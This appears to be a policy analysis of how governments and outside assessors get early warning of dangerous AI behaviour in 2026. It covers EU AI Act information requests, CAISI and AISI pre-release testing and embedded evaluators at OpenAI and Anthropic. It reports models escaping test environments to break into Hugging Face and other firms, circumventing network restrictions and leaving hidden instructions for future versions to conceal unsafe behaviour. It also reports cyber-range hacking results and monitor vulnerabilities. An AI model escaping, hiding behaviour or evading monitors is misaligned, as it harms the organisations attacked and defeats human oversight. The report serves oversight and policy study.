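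Mondaq advises companies to review their answers to formal requests thoroughly before sending them, because mistakes can lead to fines. The advice is sensible, but it suggests a drawback of using formal powers. A legal department that has to vouch for every sentence will probably take longer to answer and leave out unconfirmed worries that an engineer could mention in an informal dialogue.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

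The requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 16 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion by an AI agent but doesn't know whose it is |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, and says it has reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
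| By 21 July | OpenAI realises that its own models were responsible and, on a Commission official's account, tells the Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| By 28 July | The public learns that the same models breached four other platforms |
| By 31 July | Anthropic discovers its own incidents and, on the same official's account, tells the Commission |
| 31 July | Anthropic tells the public |
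| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

The dates for the Hugging Face intrusion come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) records the four other platforms, and AP reported Anthropic's disclosure.

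The least certain part of the timeline is when the AI Office was informed. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. The official gave no dates, so OpenAI could have done this several days or a few hours before the announcement on 21 July. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

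Even on the most generous reading, the Commission learned of every intrusion only after it had occurred. It may have learned of them shortly before the news broke, which would help a press office prepare a public response. But that notice would have protected the other four platforms only if OpenAI had known about them and the Commission had passed the warning on.

The jurisdiction problem was unusually clear in the five days from 16 to 21 July. Readers of Hugging Face's statement knew that an AI agent had attacked a major platform, but not which company's model was behind it. Even if its powers had already been in force, the AI Office wouldn't have known which developer to ask. But the Code's drafters expected few companies to have systemic-risk duties, so the Office could have sent each a short letter asking whether its test systems had contacted Hugging Face. This might have found the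 source sooner.

The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident came from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI could explain what its models had been doing beforehand and whether they had gone anywhere else.

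### From voluntary documents to a planned investigation

By autumn the list of incidents had grown. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In a speech there, Virkkunen referred to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, with targets in Europe, Australia and the US, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Virkkunen also said that the AI Office had asked in its first requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

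By 14 October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about their incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that each company received two requests and that the Commission had received their replies by 24 November.

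On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings as of 5 December.

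The Commission can demand information, test models and require corrective measures without opening formal proceedings. Proceedings are the route to a fine, and they trigger the company's rights of defence, including access to the file once it has received the preliminary findings.

The replies arrived 126 days after OpenAI's public announcement. By then OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. For the first twelve of those days the Commission had no power to compel anything, and for about two months after that it relied at least partly on what the companies chose to give it. The formal request seems to have been a way to get a fuller account of events the AI Office already knew about.

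### Does the Act cover testing?

A developer facing such an investigation could cite Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A separate exemption, for models built solely for scientific research, is unlikely to help a company that sells its models. But the developer could also cite a recital, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), which states that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release.

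Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) probably puts the Hugging Face hack outside the Act's reporting rules. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should update the law to cover risks from technology still in testing.

The Commission takes a different view. One of its officials told reporters that it would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Article 2(8) offers some support for this view, because its exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which would include a model breaking into a real company's servers.

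It is less clear that anyone was "testing" it there. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, and an escape that the developer neither planned nor noticed fits it poorly. Checking the official's condition about the EU market also requires facts that the Commission had to request from the developers, and those facts may decide whether the law applies to them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that Hugging Face is an American platform, which may be why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU.

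The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol than about the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face hack with it. The Digital SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, and an exclusion for activities before a model goes on the market doesn't obviously cover tests on a model already on sale. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with the safety filters off, which no customer could buy. That reply seems weak if both versions have the same weights, since removing a filter doesn't create a new model in any ordinary sense.

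Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. The Commission could argue that a company with such models on the market had a duty to foresee what its tests might do to others, without having to show that the Act regulates the tests themselves. But the developer would answer that Article 2(8) explicitly excludes "development", and the court would have to decide which provision takes precedence.

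The Commission's case therefore looks reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol but doubtful for any incident that involved only unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic could also dispute whether the Commission may fine them over the incidents they disclosed in July, which happened while the Act's duties applied but before the Commission could enforce them. A false reply in November would not raise this timing problem.

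### Can a request give early warning?

Article 91 lets the Commission request whatever information it needs to assess compliance, without first suspecting anything wrong. On 2 August, the AI Office could have asked every major developer about escape-proof test environments without having heard of any incident.

In practice, regulators usually suspect a problem before they make a formal request. Answers to the question about test environments would have been valuable in June. By then the AI Office had been in dialogue with developers for almost a year, but it could not compel an answer. It sent its first formal requests after Hugging Face had shown why the subject mattered.

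Requests are also slow. The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic at least 41 days after the AI Office sent its October requests. If officials in the earlier example had sent a request on 6 April, the day the engineer discovered that the model could escape, an answer at the same pace would have arrived on 17 May at the earliest, one day before the release. Officials would also have had no particular reason to write on 6 April, because only the developer knew about the discovery. The Commission can set a shorter deadline, but a developer has more reason to check its answer carefully when a mistake can cost it 3% of its turnover.

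Even a prompt and truthful answer may leave out the most important information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that much of a safety assessment consists of judgement calls that developers present as technical method. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI assumed the model could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. OpenAI disclosed this choice, which is the cautious one. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a less dangerous model from the same test results, and officials who requested the scores might never think to ask how it had treated refusals. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such choices arise and require every developer to explain its decision at each one. This would help with choices that officials can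 foresee, but not with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

Requests are more likely to provide early warning about other companies. A request about the Hugging Face hack was bound to come too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI's disclosure gave the AI Office a reason to ask every other developer whether its models could get out in the same way. Anthropic disclosed its incidents ten days later, and Virkkunen's list in October included two more major developers. A developer that hasn't had an incident yet may find the weakness while preparing its answer, before any model has used it.

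This use of requests depends on the outcome of the dispute over the research exemption. The Commission may demand additional information only if it is necessary for assessing compliance with the Act. If the Court of Justice decided that the Act doesn't apply to tests on unreleased models, developers could argue that questions about those tests are not necessary for assessing compliance, and refuse to answer them.

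## Voluntary agreements to test models before release

Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can look for dangers that neither they nor the developer expected, while officials who request information must already know what to ask about. The American and British testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, cannot require developers to provide models. They get access through voluntary agreements, so how much warning they receive depends on the terms of those agreements and on whether developers keep cooperating.

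### How a test works

The institute and the developer first agree on terms. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation before a model's public release, assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST, which houses the centre. Governments accept restrictions in return for access. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that set up a second route for voluntary testing, offers developers confidentiality, intellectual property protection, precautions against insider leaks and limits on how officials use the model.

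The developer then provides a version of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want this version because a commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In July 2026, the two institutes compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models. They ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most these models could do, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

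Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing it or defeating the safeguards. To learn what an ordinary customer could do, evaluators have to attack the model with its safeguards on. AISI did this before the release of Claude Fable 5 and made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

AISI measures models' hacking skills with narrow tasks, which test individual skills at four levels of difficulty, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. In a cyber range, the model has to plan and carry out a long attack on its own. Evaluators repeat each attack several times because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. In the US, CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use questions and methods too dangerous to show to people without a security clearance.

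Afterwards, the evaluators tell the developer what they found. The developer can fix a weakness, add safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. In the US, experts from other agencies may also take part in the evaluations, and they give CAISI regular feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce it convenes. The public learns about the results last, and only if the institute publishes any of them.

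### CAISI's agreements

The American centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed the centre in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme for AI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its voluntary agreements to test models before release, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Meta is not among them, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier lab now took part.

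NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements, a respectable pace for such a small centre. However, the agreements also cover work after release. Evaluations done then may be good science, but they come too late to warn anyone about the release. NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations were done before release.

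The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department later removed the details of the May agreements from its website without explanation. It also reported that several federal officials object that foreign spies would target unreleased models once the government has access to them. Their concern is reasonable, especially for copies without safeguards, which would be the most useful to steal. The risk is smaller if evaluators only send questions to a model on the developer's own servers, because then the government holds no weights for spies to steal.

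According to its current description on the NIST website, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and is meant to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model that deceives its developer or escapes from a test environment fits this list poorly unless it also hacks a computer system.

### AISI's arrangements

AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In May 2026, Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI similar to its American agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks that can emerge once a system is in use, such as AI-driven cyberattacks. A developer may also value being able to tell customers that government experts have examined its model.

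AISI's access to a model can continue after release. AISI describes its first work on Claude Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing, and it later received a newer version of the same model. It also tests open-weight models, which anyone can download without an agreement, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies. AISI usually has to wait until the weights of these models are public, so its tests give no warning before release.

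The American and British institutes have also tested models together. According to NIST, they tested an unreleased model when both were still called safety institutes. They tested Kimi K3 a week after its release.

### What the tests have found

The best-documented case of 2026 is Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models at a time when hacking performance was already improving quickly.

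AISI first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to a summary of the report on the security blog appsecadventures (2026).

AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The table shows how far different models got on average in AISI's spring tests and in the joint assessment with CAISI that July.

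| Model | Tested | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Spring 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | By July 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | By July 2026 | 28.5 |

The range is easier to attack than a real network because it has no defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a path to full control existed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that a model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

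In May, AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more in favour of the newer version almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally capable. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before. The second round shows how quickly a pre-release result can go out of date, and AISI could correct its estimate only because it got access again.

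The joint assessment of Kimi K3 had a different purpose because the model was already available online and Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 27 July. The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

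Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had just become the first model to finish it. Anyone who read AISI's spring results therefore had roughly three months to prepare for a downloadable model with some of the same ability, though much less reliable. This may be the most valuable kind of warning that pre-release tests provide. The tests came shortly before Anthropic's own limited release, but well before a company that had given neither institute early access released a model with similar abilities.

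### Has a test changed a release?

NIST says its agreements help drive voluntary product improvements, but its announcement gives no example. Developers have little reason to publicise weaknesses they have fixed, so the tests may have led to improvements that were never made public.

The clearest case in 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released the model to a restricted group for two weeks while the US government was working out its new review process. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes that the process had no published criteria or fixed timelines, and that developers probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. Outsiders don't know whether evaluators found something specific in GPT-5.6 or officials simply wanted more time, so the case shows that a review can delay a wider release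 but not that a test result caused this delay.

In the same period, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. The order was compulsory and issued under a different law, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would have noticed it. The threat of a shutdown may lead developers to submit more models for testing, but it could also make them more careful about what they admit when they do.

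### What limits the warning

Confidentiality restricts whom evaluators can warn. In the earlier example, a testing institute discovers on 11 May, seven days before release, that a model can escape. If its agreement forbids disclosure, the institute can tell the developer but not the network operators who might have to defend themselves. It may also be unable to tell a regulator, even one that could demand the details if it knew about the discovery.

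Short testing periods make rare behaviour hard to find. During training, Mythos Preview got round its network restrictions in about one in 10,000 sessions. A team that runs 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of seeing behaviour that rare. Longer access helps evaluators, but the developer still runs far more sessions, both in training and in everyday work.

Evaluators can also miss problems by checking only the result. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that older tests of an agent booking a flight checked only whether the booking was correct. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass. Kimi K3 illustrates how much depends on what evaluators test for. The July assessment measured its ability to attack, and in August the model escaped from a third party's test environment onto the open internet, according to a letter to the Commerce Department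 from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman.

Developers are also free to stop submitting models, and some have withheld models from AISI. Even an institute with full access cannot delay a release if the developer disagrees with its findings.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, considers this arrangement too weak to count as meaningful oversight. Hatheway notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's main point of contact in government, and argues that it is not independent of the companies whose models it tests. Hatheway would rather fund a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, which would publish their methods and results. But these institutes would also need access to models, and unless the law required developers to provide it, they too would depend on developers' cooperation. CAISI's friendly relationship with the industry is probably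 one reason it receives unreleased models at all, but keeping that access means it can't upset many developers.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks. In these, they could promise to tell a government about dangerous findings with or without an access agreement. Such a promise would carry some legal weight in California, where the state can enforce frameworks.

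The frameworks contain few firmly worded promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

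Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depend on terms like "severe" that have no measurable definition. This weakens any promise to inform a government once a model crosses a threshold, since the company also decides whether the model has crossed it. An official could rarely show that a company had broken such a promise.

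Most frameworks also scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. They mainly cover fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A regulator would want to know if a model stopped other people's evaluation jobs or posted details of its own escape online, but this behavior might not trigger any action under such a framework.

Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. But Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its text. Anthropic, for instance, briefed senior US officials about Mythos Preview before its release. A company that does more than it has promised can stop doing so without breaking any commitment.

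### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second federal route for testing models. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

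A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides also choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to these other partners, not from the public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April. If the order had been in force, the government could have had access from 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic began using the model internally. But the period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that gave the government one day would also be within the terms. An earlier draft had a period of 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government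 access to frontier models*. Under that draft, access could have started on 7 January, well before internal use began.

The order also told agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If evaluators learn that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, the clearinghouse could help get such flaws repaired before the model is widely available. Like the testing, the clearinghouse relies on voluntary cooperation.

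Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model that could help with biological weapons but was mediocre at cyberattacks might never count as covered. The order states explicitly that it creates no licence or approval requirement. Developers can't use the order itself to sue the government if an agency breaks its promises, so a cautious company would want a separate contract before handing over its most valuable product.

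A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to review such models before release, but objects that developers can't tell in advance whether a model will be covered, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. Export controls offer a precedent for clearer rules. For decades, the government has published thresholds for them, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the period ends, unless officials name a legal power to restrict it and give their reasons.

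Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem. The NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. This would take time, which is scarce under a 30-day limit, but it still seems worth doing for the benchmark itself, because agencies can have that checked before any model arrives.

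### The halt to CAISI's public reports

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Concern was growing at the time that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

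If this account is right, the halt did little direct damage to the federal government's own early warning. It mainly hurt authorities and companies that relied on the public reports because they have no access agreement. California's emergency office and a hospital's security team, for example, can read published evaluations but can't attend TRAINS meetings.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research wherever possible. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies build on each other's work. The case for secrecy is stronger for details that would help an attacker, such as how evaluators got a model to exploit a particular flaw, than for an overall score or the fact that a test took place.

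The halt was partial. CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released after the instruction. The Kimi K3 assessment reports results for Chinese models by name but gives only group averages for the strongest American models. Khanna wrote in August that CAISI was also publishing less about Chinese models, having dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI, in October.

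The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, because the centre has published some research since June, but it has stopped publishing the results outsiders most need for early warning, those on named, unreleased American models.

### The White House accord

In late September 2026, after AI agents had escaped over the summer, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord commits their companies to "four layers of controls and audits" to make sure that models act as intended, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The layers include internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The leaders also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.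 President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

The accord is voluntary, and none of the commitments CBS News describes requires a company to give the government a model, report an incident to it or send it an audit. If an outside auditor found that a model had escaped, the company could inform its board and then postpone the release, or even go ahead with it, without telling the government. The Associated Press reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

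The accord could still help indirectly, because an audit leaves a written record that a regulator with legal powers could later demand. The AI Office, for example, already asks developers what they do with outside safety recommendations. But if officials request the record only after an incident, it comes too late to warn them and can only serve as evidence of what went wrong.

Some officials want more than the accord provides. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force that Trump set up after the meeting, said on 12 October that developers must test their products before release and notify the government when problems arise, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also said the task force was considering how the government could independently check companies' safety claims. Under one option, outside auditors would report to company boards,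 while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement.

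## Outside assessors working inside developers

The White House accord leaves each company to find its own outside auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further by letting some outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors may notice a danger months before a testing institute receives the model, but a government is much less certain to hear about it.

### What an assessor can see from inside

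Visiting testers usually get one version of a model and must finish by a deadline. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and that the EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses it, and talk to staff.

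Access during training matters because a model can develop unwanted behaviour and then lose it, or learn to hide it, before anyone outside sees the model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester given only the finished model would have had no particular reason to look for these instructions.

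Assessors with access to a developer's incident log can also see the near misses that the reporting laws leave out, and there may be many. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Conversations with staff are harder to replace with documents, because an engineer who is uneasy about a test result may never say so in a report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

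None of this helps much if the visit is short. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit to investigate on site, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

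Assessors need less time to answer a narrow question. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise at OpenAI that was similar and about as successful. Assessors can therefore learn something useful within weeks about a system the company has pointed them to, but they probably need much longer to find problems that nobody has identified.

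### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks (the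 risks of a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks to other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

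Anthropic had earlier wanted more control than this, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

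METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

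In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots and sets out rules on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

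| Assessor | Team or period | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but no results on models used only internally |
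| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not fixed publicly | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable while engineers fix a weakness that an attacker could use, but outsiders who might need to protect themselves won't know about it in the meantime.

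Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these assessments. The team will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will supply code, data, and training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but may withhold it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

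OpenAI has tighter control over what employees tell Apollo Research. It chooses which employees the team can speak to, but the team can suggest people. If someone else approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team can publish what it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

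This arrangement works poorly for an employee with a concern, who must either already be on the approved list or accept that the company will find out about the conversation. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly over how they had shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Other employees will have noticed the dismissals, whether or not they were justified.

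METR's assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its assignment at Anthropic. Within a single training run, METR can set its own priorities, query intermediate versions of the model and read monitoring records. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller than METR proposed. The two organisations have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

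Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task). A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results influence release decisions. That would be more useful to a regulator than the first pilot, because good tests offer little protection if managers can ignore the results.

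OpenAI has not delivered the access Altman promised. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and thezvi adds that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The studies are still worthwhile, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But four specialists with separate assignments could all do excellent work and still miss a danger that none of the assignments covers.

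### Who pays

El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no money from companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The companies give METR access to models and let it test them for free, so it could lose much of the access its work depends on if it fell out with them.

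Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic's minimum share averages $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

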